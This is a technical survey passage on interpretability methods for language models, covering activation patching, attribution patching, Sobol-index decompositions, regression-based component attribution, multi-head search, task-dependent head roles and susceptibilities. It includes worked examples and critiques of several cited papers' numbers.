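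Real components don't follow each other so exactly. In 185 runs on three models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches always revealed at least some trace of the interactions being tested. But in 171 runs, the interaction they predicted from the link between the two components was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both at once. The interaction may still be small in practice. For one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

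### Zeros, averages and donors

A researcher can also remove a component's contribution without a donor, by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many prompts (mean ablation). Researchers can use these three kinds of replacement to answer different questions.

| Replacement | Question | How it can create an abnormal state |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Does the model need any contribution from this component? | The component may never produce a vector close to zero |
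| Average over prompts | Does the model need the part of the contribution that varies between prompts? | The average may not resemble any real activation |
| Activation from a donor | Does the difference between these two prompts affect the answer through this component? | The activation is real but may not fit the rest of the run |

Zeroing a component also removes whatever it contributes on every prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that the first MLP block in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on every task, so a large effect from zeroing it is weak evidence about a particular behaviour. Replacing a component's output with its average keeps the constant contribution, but if the component produces 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, the average is close to 0, which corresponds to neither.

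A donor lets the researcher choose which difference to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A donor about the Louvre helps find the components that process the landmark, and a donor with the same sentence in Italian helps find those that process the language. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also prefers donors, because more interpretability projects had used them. It cites an earlier argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could actually have.

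### When a patch creates an abnormal state

Donors reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that it remains for patches that replace only some entries of a vector. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Replacing a component's whole activation avoids the problem at the component itself, but the residual stream then contains a mixture of two runs.

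An abnormal state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but misleading if it triggers a computation that the model doesn't use on normal text, because the patch can then produce the expected answer in the wrong way. The noise in causal tracing seems to have disrupted later computation like this. In GPT-2 small, a few heads complete IOI sentences by copying the name they attend to. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean sentences. Replacing the repeated name with the other one reversed the names' roles, and the heads still behaved normally. Adding noise to the repeated name instead split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered about half of the logit difference (0.49) after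 noise, compared with all of it (1.04) after a replacement.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tries to detect bad patches by measuring how far the new activation lies from normal ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from the average by how much activations usually vary in each direction. The library flags distances above 2, and labels a flagged patch harmful if it also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. The threshold of 2 looks much too low for long vectors. In a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28 from the mean, so nearly every activation would exceed the threshold, patched or not. The 10% rule would then label patches to almost every important component harmful.

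Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such distances on four models by adding hidden pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt. Switching the pathways off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than chance at identifying these interventions. They tended to be closer to normal activations than the interventions that worked without a hidden pathway, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate the pathway.

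Their own test instead forces each MLP neuron in later layers back into the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, none of the successful full patches lost more than a typical prompt's logit difference. This is encouraging for ordinary activation patching, but the test caught at most 2.6% of the wrong successes when each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It caught 80% to 94% when the hidden pathway pushed neurons out of that range.

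### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Patching every head and MLP block of a 32-layer model on 500 prompts takes 528,000 passes, as calculated earlier. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient per pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then computes the gradient of the output measure $F$ in the changed run. For a component with activation $o$, the estimated effect of restoring it is

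$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_o F(x')^\top \big(o(x) - o(x')\big)$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the changed one. This is the first-order expansion that Liu and Chu used for whole layers, applied to one component. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 1,500 passes for 500 pairs, however many components there are.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations, so it fails when the function is strongly curved there. Suppose the output is $1/(1+e^{-o})$, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, and that $o$ is −6 in the changed run and 6 in the clean run. Restoring the clean value raises the output by 0.995. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × 12 = 0.03, and the researcher would probably discard the component. The estimate can also be too large. If $o$ is 0 in the changed run, the slope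 there is 0.25, and the estimate for moving to 6 is 1.5, three times the true effect of 0.5.

Attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out in the same way when one token gets nearly all the attention. A researcher can compute a second estimate with the gradient from the clean run, which approximates the effect of inserting. They can then patch the components where the two estimates disagree. This won't catch every error. In the first example, the slope at 6 is also 0.0025, so both estimates are 0.03. Attribution patching is therefore safer for choosing components to patch than for ruling them out.

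### Measuring replacement and removal on one scale

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) infer what a component does by comparing the effects of replacing and zeroing its activation. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD), combines patching with Sobol sensitivity indices, which describe how a model's output depends on its inputs.

They divide the model into groups, one attention block and one MLP block per layer, which gives 24 groups for GPT-2 small. The output $Y$ is the logit difference. To match donors, they describe each prompt by its $Y$ and by the total size of each layer's direct contributions to the logits, then standardise these features. Each prompt gets a donor from its ten nearest neighbours. They then run the prompt twice for each group, once with the donor's activation at the last token and once with zeros there, and compute

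$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$$

The denominator is the average squared difference between the outputs of two random prompts. A replacement index of 1 therefore means that replacing one group's activation changes the output as much as switching to a different prompt. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive $\delta$ as a sign that the group carries content, since the wrong content does more damage than no content, and a negative $\delta$ as a sign that the group supports the computation in a way that depends less on its content.

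These indices are causal because their numerators compare a normal run with an altered one, whereas the variance of an activation involves no altered runs. In the earlier four-prompt example, the output was twice A's activation, and B had eight times A's variance but no effect. Replacing B's activation with its value on any other prompt leaves the output unchanged, so B's replacement index is 0. Doing the same with A changes the output by an average squared amount of 13.3 over all pairs of prompts, which is exactly twice the variance of the output, so A's index is 1.

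If the groups vary independently, replacing one can't change the output more than replacing all of them, so the ideal replacement index never exceeds 1. When a group's index is higher than 1, Guo and colleagues don't interpret that group, because the intervention may have created an abnormal state or the estimate may be unstable. Across three tasks, they excluded 3 of 72 results for this reason, all in the first layer and none in factual recall. In one of these, replacing the first MLP's activation moved the correct token from first place to 3,408th.

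They apply the same warning to zeroing, although the bound doesn't hold there. In the four-prompt example, setting A to zero changes the outputs by 0, 2, 4 and 6. The average squared change is 14, so the index is 1.05 even though nothing has gone wrong in the model. The difference $\delta$ is −0.05, so A would count as not mainly carrying content, although it determines the whole output.

The sign of $\delta$ depends on something simpler than content. Suppose a group adds an amount $c$ to the logit difference, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over prompts, and that the donor is independent of the prompt. Replacement changes the output by the difference between two draws of $c$, and zeroing changes it by $c$ itself, so

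$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma^2 - \mu^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Guo and colleagues derive the same result with error terms. The result implies that $\delta$ is positive whenever a group's contribution varies by more than its average size. A constant shift in the contribution, offset elsewhere in the model, could reverse the sign of $\delta$ without changing any answer.

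### The first MLP in factual recall

The main experiment used 500 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 small. For the first MLP block, Guo and colleagues report a difference of 0.103 between the two indices and a ratio of 2.31. Together these determine both indices:

$$ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{0.103}{2.31 - 1} \approx 0.08, \qquad ST_{\text{swap}} \approx 2.31 \times 0.0786 \approx 0.18$$

In the simple model above, the ratio can't exceed 2. The excess could come from sampling error or from later layers responding nonlinearly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the ratio was 5.37, which is harder to reconcile with the simple model.

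The replacement index ranks this MLP first of the 24 groups. Zero ablation ranks it 9th, direct contribution to the logits 11th, and a refined form of attribution patching 13th. Guo and colleagues conclude that methods based on removal underestimate components that carry content.

The paper's numbers suggest a different explanation. The second-highest replacement index was at most a third of the highest, or about 0.06, and no group's zeroing index exceeded its replacement index by more than 0.007. No other group's zeroing index can therefore exceed 0.07, so the first MLP's, at 0.08, is also the highest. The ranking that put it 9th probably used the average *drop* in the logit difference, which is how the paper defines its zero-ablation ranking in a later test. In such an average, prompts where zeroing helps cancel out prompts where it hurts. The index prevents this by squaring each change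 first, but squaring also gives a few large changes a lot of weight. The replacement index was 0.93 for one of the 22 types of fact and 0.10 or less for half of them.

A check with mean ablation doesn't settle what the MLP does either. Mean ablation gave an index of 0.103, against 0.170 for replacement on the same pairs, and Guo and colleagues take the positive difference as support for their interpretation. But in the simple model the difference would be positive whatever the group did, because mean ablation gives $\sigma^2 / 2\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is half the replacement index for every group.

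Varying the donors is more informative. Guo and colleagues paired prompts with donors that shared the prompt's subject, its relation (such as "is a citizen of") or neither, building 141 pairs of each kind from facts about 47 subjects. For the first MLP, the replacement index was 0.214 when the subject and relation both differed, 0.172 with the same subject and 0.081 with the same relation. For the attention block in layer 9 (counting from 0), sharing the subject lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation made little difference. They conclude that the early MLP carries the relation and the later attention block retrieves information about the subject.

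The result for layer 9 is fairly convincing, because the index was lower for pairs with the same subject even though they were less closely matched. Their median difference in $Y$ was 1.63 times as large as for pairs with the same relation. For the first MLP, the looser matching could have inflated the 0.172, which would favour the conclusion. The paper describes the looser matching as making that result conservative, which seems backwards.

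The first MLP may also be responding to something simpler than the relation, such as the prompt's last word. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Replacing the MLP's activation at the last token moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from 1st to 95th place. But the MLP's input there contains only the last word and whatever the first attention block has added to it, so the replacement may have acted much like changing "by" to "in". Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, so donors with the same relation would be less disruptive. Donors with a different relation but the same final word could test this explanation.

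### What the donor rule still assumes

The indices depend on how donors are chosen, because they measure the effect of swapping in the donors' activations. Matching on $Y$ could hide a real effect, because it favours donors with a similar output. In the four-prompt example, taking each donor from a prompt with a neighbouring output lowers A's index from 1 to 0.3. The choice of donors doesn't seem to matter much for GPT-2's first MLP, where random donors gave an index of 0.167 and donors from the ten nearest neighbours gave 0.152.

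Guo and colleagues match donors on the output and the size of each layer's contributions to keep the replaced activations realistic. Because they don't match the activations themselves, two matched prompts can still have incompatible activations. They bound the resulting error using quantities that nobody can measure on real prompts, so an index below 1 doesn't show that the error is small.

The rule also doesn't control for differences in wording. Matched prompts and donors still differed in their mix of relations. After the pairs were reweighted to correct for this, the MLP still ranked first, with an index of 0.197, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded features, such as the last word. The interpretation also depends on the task. For IOI sentences, the first MLP's $\delta$ was −0.122 and the layer 9 attention block's was 0.446, so the MLP would no longer count as carrying content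 on that task.

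## Intervening on many components at once

Most of the interventions described so far change one component and let the rest of the model run as usual. They can miss a component if another one can perform the same function. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it keeps at least one of two attention heads, and 0 if it loses both. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, so testing the heads one at a time would miss both.

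| Head 1 | Head 2 | Output | Best linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Kept | Removed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Removed | Kept | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

A researcher who removes one head at a time sees no change and discards both. If she runs all four combinations, she can fit a regression. With $k_1$ and $k_2$ equal to 1 for a head she keeps and 0 for one she removes, the best fit is

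$$\text{output} \approx 0.25 + 0.5\,k_1 + 0.5\,k_2$$

Each head gets 0.5 because keeping it adds 1 when the other is missing and nothing when the other is present.

We can't tell from the scores alone that the heads are redundant, because both would also get 0.5 if the model needed both heads, or if each added half of the output. The errors differ between these cases. They are zero if the heads' contributions add up, and if the model needs both heads, they have the opposite signs to the errors for redundant heads. For redundant heads, adding a product term removes the errors, since the output is exactly $k_1 + k_2 - k_1k_2$. The product's coefficient of −1 is the interaction term from the previous section, and each error is a quarter of its size.

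Running every combination is only feasible for a handful of components. Twenty heads already have more than a million combinations.

### Redundancy and compensation

In this example, neither head's output changes when the other is removed. In other cases, a later component compensates for an ablation by changing its output. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later head subtracts half of whatever the first head adds. The total is normally 2. Removing the first head brings it to 0, so that head's effect appears to be 2. If the researcher removes the first head but holds the later one at its usual −2, the total falls to −2, which shows that the first head's direct contribution was 4.

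Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, review earlier reports of such "self-repair", where later layers counteract an ablation in an earlier one. They also mention that Rushing and Nanda question the word "repair", because an ablated model is already in a state it doesn't reach on normal text.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence that the effect of changing several attention heads together isn't the sum of their separate effects. It uses sentences such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she", with a donor sentence that ends in "he", and replaces the attention weights of chosen heads with those from the donor. The score is the relative increase in the ratio of the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation to that of a stereotypical one, so 0.1 means that the ratio rose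 by 10%.

In GPT2-medium, patching the best single head gave a score of 0.377 on the WinoBias sentences. Patching the 38 heads with the highest individual scores together gave 0.374, no better than the best head alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, on the similar WinoGender set, the score fell from 0.450 to 0.366 when the researchers patched the top 40% of heads instead of the top 10%.

### Component attribution by regression

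Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, extend the two-head regression to thousands of components by sampling the combinations. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one example at a time:

1. Choose an output measure $Y$. They use the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one.
2. Pick a random subset of the components, such as 2.5% of them, set their weights to zero and record the output. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
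3. Fit a linear model, where $k_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ kept component $j$ and 0 if not:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \sum_i \Big(b + \sum_j w_j k_{ij} - Y_i\Big)^2$$

4. Ablate new random subsets and correlate the outputs with the model's predictions.

The coefficient $w_j$ is the component's score. Shah and colleagues mainly studied image classifiers, but they also tested two language models. The components in the language models were single rows of weight matrices or blocks of ten rows, which are much smaller than attention heads.

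| | GPT-2, predicting words in short stories | Phi-2, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 64,512 | 55,552 |
| Ablations used for fitting | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Correlation on unseen subsets, 5% ablated | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2.5% ablated | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1% ablated | 0.89 | 0.66 |

These correlations are averages over 1,000 examples for GPT-2 and 500 for Phi-2. A correlation of 0.85 means the scores account for about 72% of the variance in the output on new subsets, and a correlation of 0.66 means they account for about 44%. Correlation is also a lenient test, because predictions that were all double the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

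Shah and colleagues compared COAR with simpler methods only on image classifiers. With 5% of one classifier's components ablated, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating each component alone.

COAR needs one forward pass per ablation and example, which comes to 200 million passes for the GPT-2 experiment and 50 million for Phi-2. Ablating every component separately would have taken about 65 million and 28 million passes, respectively. Some of COAR's passes can be saved by using fewer ablations. In an image classifier, using a fifth as many lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. Choosing larger components saves many more passes, because a regression on GPT-2's attention heads has only 144 scores to estimate instead of 64,512.

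The share of components ablated affects how well the method detects redundancy. In the two-head example, a head matters only when the other is missing, so its score is roughly the probability that the other is missing. That score was 0.5 when all four combinations were equally common, but with 2.5% of components ablated it would be only about 0.025, and both heads would be missing in about 125 of 200,000 runs. A linear model that ignored the interaction would still predict the result for nearly every unseen subset correctly, so high accuracy on random subsets doesn't rule out many backup components in the language model. Ablating more components at once would expose these backups, but it would also take the language model further from its normal state.

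### Why random ablation supports causal claims

In the earlier four-prompt example, where the output was twice A's activation, a regression on recorded activations gave B a slope of 0.68 although B had no effect.

Now suppose the researcher takes the prompt with an output of 6 and, on each run, flips one coin to decide whether to keep A and another to decide whether to keep B. The output is 6 whenever she keeps A and 0 otherwise. B is present in about half of the runs with A and about half of the runs without it. With enough runs, the regression gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 0. B's score would be 0 even if she left A out of the regression, because omitted-variable bias requires the two predictors to be correlated, and independent coin flips aren't.

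This is why a regression on ablations can support causal claims when a regression on observed activations can't. In an ordinary run, the network determines which activations occur together, so a component can get credit for something that happens elsewhere. In COAR, the analyst assigns the ablations at random, so nothing in the network can influence which components are missing. This protects against confounders that she hasn't thought of as well as those she has. (COAR's subsets have a fixed size, so removing one component makes removing another very slightly less likely. With 64,512 components, the resulting correlation is about −0.00002.)

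Random ablation also gives a positive score to both a component that affects the output through a later component and the later component itself, because removing either one eliminates the output. A regression on activations can miss the earlier component.

A COAR score still supports only a narrow causal claim. The score is the average effect, on one example, of zeroing a component's weights while a random set of other components is also ablated. Shah and colleagues note that these ablations, too, create abnormal activations. To explain the effect of the word "carefully" rather than the whole answer, a researcher could run COAR on the prompts with and without the word and subtract the scores.

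Shah and colleagues compared components this way in an image classifier that had learned to answer "airplane" whenever a small blue square appeared. They computed scores for ten pairs of images, with and without the square, and used a t-test to find the components whose scores differed most. Ablating 25 components, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. The linear scores were therefore good enough to find a set of components through which one specific change to the input affected the output.

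### Searching for the most influential set

One can also search for the set of heads with the largest joint effect. There are more than $10^{52}$ ways to choose 38 of GPT2-medium's 384 heads, so the search must be approximate. Top-k selection tests each head alone and keeps the k heads with the largest effects, which works only if the effects are roughly additive. Greedy selection starts with the head that has the largest effect and repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect of the set. This accounts for interactions, but selecting 40% of GPT2-medium's heads takes about 47,000 runs over the dataset, compared with 384 for top-k.

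Yan and colleagues instead give every component a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal activation $h_i$ with the donor's activation $h'_i$:

$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h'_i$$

Since the mixture changes smoothly, they can use gradient descent to adjust all the numbers together. With $\ell$ as the score, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

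The first penalty favours small sets, and the second pushes each number towards 0 or 1. They strengthen both penalties during the search and stop once few enough components have a value above 0.5. The results for GPT2-medium on WinoGender were:

| Method | Score with 10% of heads | Score with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
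| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The gradient search was 229 times faster than greedy selection and scored the same or slightly lower wherever Yan and colleagues ran both, but they didn't run greedy selection on any model larger than GPT2-medium. With 40% of the heads in GPT2-xl, the gradient search scored higher than top-k (0.212 against 0.188). With 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, it scored lower than top-k on WinoGender (0.366 against 0.450).

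The researchers chose the heads and computed the scores on the same small set of 44 WinoGender sentences. The comparison therefore measures how well each method searches, but it doesn't show that the selected heads would have the same effect on other sentences.

The gap was far larger for individual MLP neurons. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", with "The man said that" as the donor, top-k reached a score of 103 with up to 5% of GPT2-medium's neurons, and the gradient search reached 68 million. Yan and colleagues describe the almost exponential growth of the score as a surprising non-linearity, but much of it may come from how the score is defined. The score is based on a ratio of probabilities, and effects that add in the logit difference multiply in that ratio. If one neuron doubles the ratio and another triples it, their separate scores are 1 and 2. Together they make the ratio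 six times as large, which gives a score of 5 rather than their sum of 3, even though the neurons don't interact in terms of logits.

If every prompt responded equally, a score of 68 million would be a shift of 18 in the logit difference, which is still very large. An ordinary sentence about a man seems unlikely to make "he" that much more probable than "she", so the search may have found a combination of activations that the model never produces by itself. The choice of measure can't explain the results for heads, however, because multiplication makes joint effects larger than the sum of the individual effects, and the joint effects of the top-ranked heads were too small.

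### When a head's role depends on the task

Components interact with the prompt as well as with one another, so a head's score on one prompt may not hold on another. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) changed the task while keeping the facts fixed. They told the model which arrows exist between three points, A, B and C, and asked either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether an arrow runs directly from A to C.

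In each model, they followed a shallow, a middle and a deep attention head, along with the residual stream at a later layer. They measured two things. A head's *importance* is the fall in the logit difference when they replace its activation with an average. Its *influence* on a later site is how far that site's activation moves when they push the head's output in a fixed direction:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

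Here $z_j^{+}$ is the position of site $j$ along its own fixed direction after a forward push of size $\delta$ on head $i$, and $z_j^{-}$ is its position after a backward push of the same size.

Influence changed with the instruction in all five models. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when the question changed from the path to the direct arrow, the shallow head's influence on the deep head rose from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on the middle head rose from −0.015 to 0.001.

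Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance did. That comparison is weak because they measured change as the angle between two lists of numbers. One number, the residual stream's, made up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance lists, so the angle between those lists had to be small. When they compared the heads alone, importance changed more than influence in two of the four models.

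Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the prompts listed numbered facts and the instruction asked about fact 1 or fact 2. The researchers added a fixed vector to the activations in an early layer to switch the model from one task to the other without changing the text. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the vector changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two tasks required different answers, and on none of the 512 where they required the same one. Adding random vectors instead changed no answers.

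The heads now responded to a different fact. When the instruction still asked about fact 1, the share of the deep head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. Other heads switched too. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch from one fact to the other, the median late-layer head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

Yet restoring the middle or the deep head to its output from before the edit undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. We would expect this if many heads carry the same information and compensate for one another, but also if a hundred heads each added about 1% of the effect with no redundancy. Distinguishing these explanations would require restoring many heads together, which should undo more than the sum of their separate effects if they compensate for one another.

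The change of task also matters for predicting what an intervention will do. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett measured how changes in the middle head's output alter the deep head's output, and summarised the relationship in two linear maps, one with the edit and one without. They then used the maps to predict the result of a new intervention on the middle head. In Gemma, the map from the matching condition gave a squared error 53.6% lower than an average of the two maps did, but in Qwen the error was only 5.0% lower.

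So a researcher who scores heads on the "now" version of a prompt shouldn't assume the scores apply to the "carefully" version. These two prompts probably differ much less than two tasks with opposite answers do, but she can check whether the scores carry over by repeating the ablations on both.

### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues change the weights of a component and ask how it would respond if the *training data* shifted slightly, for example towards legal texts or computer code. Let $q$ be the distribution of the original data, $q'$ that of the new texts, and $h$ the share of new texts, so that the mixture is $(1-h)q + hq'$. If a model with weights $w$ has average loss $L(w)$ on the original data and $L'(w)$ on the new texts, its loss on the mixture is $L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)$, where $\Delta L = L' - L$.

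Rather than retrain the model, they consider a probability distribution over weights close to the trained ones, $w^*$:

$$p_h(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\,\big(L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)\big) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

Weights with a lower loss are more probable, and the last term keeps them near $w^*$. The constants $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strong these two preferences are. For a component $C$, let $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ increases from zero:

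$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle \phi_C \rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\, \Delta L\big)$$

The second equality holds because $h$ appears only in the exponent. Differentiating the exponential gives a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, and differentiating the normalising constant gives the product of averages that makes the result a covariance. We can therefore estimate the response to a shift in the data without shifting the data, by sampling weights around the trained model and computing both losses for each sample.

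The same formula works for a single token $y$ after a context $x$, with $\ell_{xy} - L$ in place of $\Delta L$, where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. Suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the token's loss exceeds the average loss by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.0013, so the susceptibility is −0.0013. Changes to this head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction. In practice, they first subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens.

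The method assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, that the shift is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the sampled weights represent the distribution well. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the samples come from noisy gradient steps and successive samples resemble one another. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood.

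Their estimate also departs from the formula by averaging $\phi_C$ over samples in which only the component's weights move, while using a single average of $\Delta L$ from samples in which all the weights move. This adds a term equal to the average of $\phi_C$ times the difference between the average $\Delta L$ in the two kinds of sample. If moving all the weights changes the losses much more than moving one head's weights does, that difference will be nearly the same for every head.

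Baker and colleagues tested the method on a model with two layers, 16 attention heads, no MLP blocks and 3 million parameters. They computed the susceptibility of every head to a large sample of tokens and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated the starts of words from their ends, which they interpret as evidence that the model had learned to divide text into words. The mismatch in the estimate might also contribute to a pattern that all heads share.

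The second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated 11 of the heads from the five that earlier work had identified as the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. The same separation appeared in all four training runs examined.

Susceptibilities and ablation measure different things, so a head's susceptibility can't substitute for the effect of removing it. Baker and colleagues compared the two token by token, for two heads on two datasets, and found almost no correlation. They see this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information.

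Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They grouped tokens to which the heads had similar susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as opening brackets in mathematical functions, or words like "thus" and "therefore". Half the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders, which learn features from activations, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues estimated that covering every attention head in one version of a model that size would cost about $5,000.

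None of this measures sensitivity to a prompt in the sense of the "carefully" example, where the weights stay fixed. A susceptibility describes how a component's weights would respond if certain texts became more common in training. To get closer to the example, one could subtract the susceptibilities for the same answer $y$ after the prompts $x$ and $x'$, without and with the word:

$$\chi_{x'y} - \chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_{x'y} - \ell_{xy}\big)$$

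This shows whether changes to a head that harm the model in general also widen the gap between the two prompts. Even then, the covariance relates two effects of changing the head's weights, and doesn't show that the word changes the answer by changing what the head does.

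## Attributing behaviour to weight matrices and testing it by editing

Although the weight matrices are the same with and without "carefully", a matrix can still contribute to the difference, because its output depends on the vector it receives. Take a small matrix and two inputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

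Setting the 5 to zero has no effect on the first input but removes most of the output on the second, so we can't tell from the matrix alone whether the 5 matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation that a network seems to leave many of its parameters unused on any one input, for instance because the current activation is zero in the directions they read from.

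Interventions on weights are also harder to confine than patches, which change an activation on one prompt, often at one token. An edited matrix acts on every token of every prompt, so researchers also have to check what else the edit changed.

### A gradient ranking of matrices

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, ranked the matrices of Llama-2 models by their role in adversarial robustness, which is how well a model copes with small edits designed to make it fail. They ran each model on ordinary and adversarial versions of three classification tasks and computed

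$$a_i = \left\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right\|_2, \qquad \Delta_i = \big|a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{adv}}\big|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $h_i$ is the activation that layer $i$ produces (they count each matrix as a layer). The product of gradient and activation estimates the effect of setting $h_i$ to zero, like attribution patching with zeros in place of a donor. No weights appear in the formula, so this is really a ranking of what the matrices output.

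The norm also discards the sign. If the product is a single number that changes from 0.5 on the clean text to −0.5 on the adversarial text, $\Delta_i$ is zero even though the layer's estimated effect has reversed.

The embedding matrix ranked first in all eight models, and the down-projection matrix of the MLP blocks was always in the top four. The embedding's high rank is expected, because an adversarial edit replaces tokens and the embedding is where the replacement enters the network. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the three MLP matrices ranked second to fourth. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the key and query matrices ranked third and fourth, and Asante and colleagues conclude that model size helps determine which matrices matter for robustness.

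The scores for the 7-billion-parameter base model suggest another reading.

| Task | Embedding | Down | Gate | Up | Key | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| MNLI (logical inference) | 0.523 | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.189 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

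The ranking uses averages that MNLI dominates because its scores are much larger. On the other two tasks, the key matrix scores higher than the gate and up matrices, as it does in the larger models. The same is true of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Much of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from one task.

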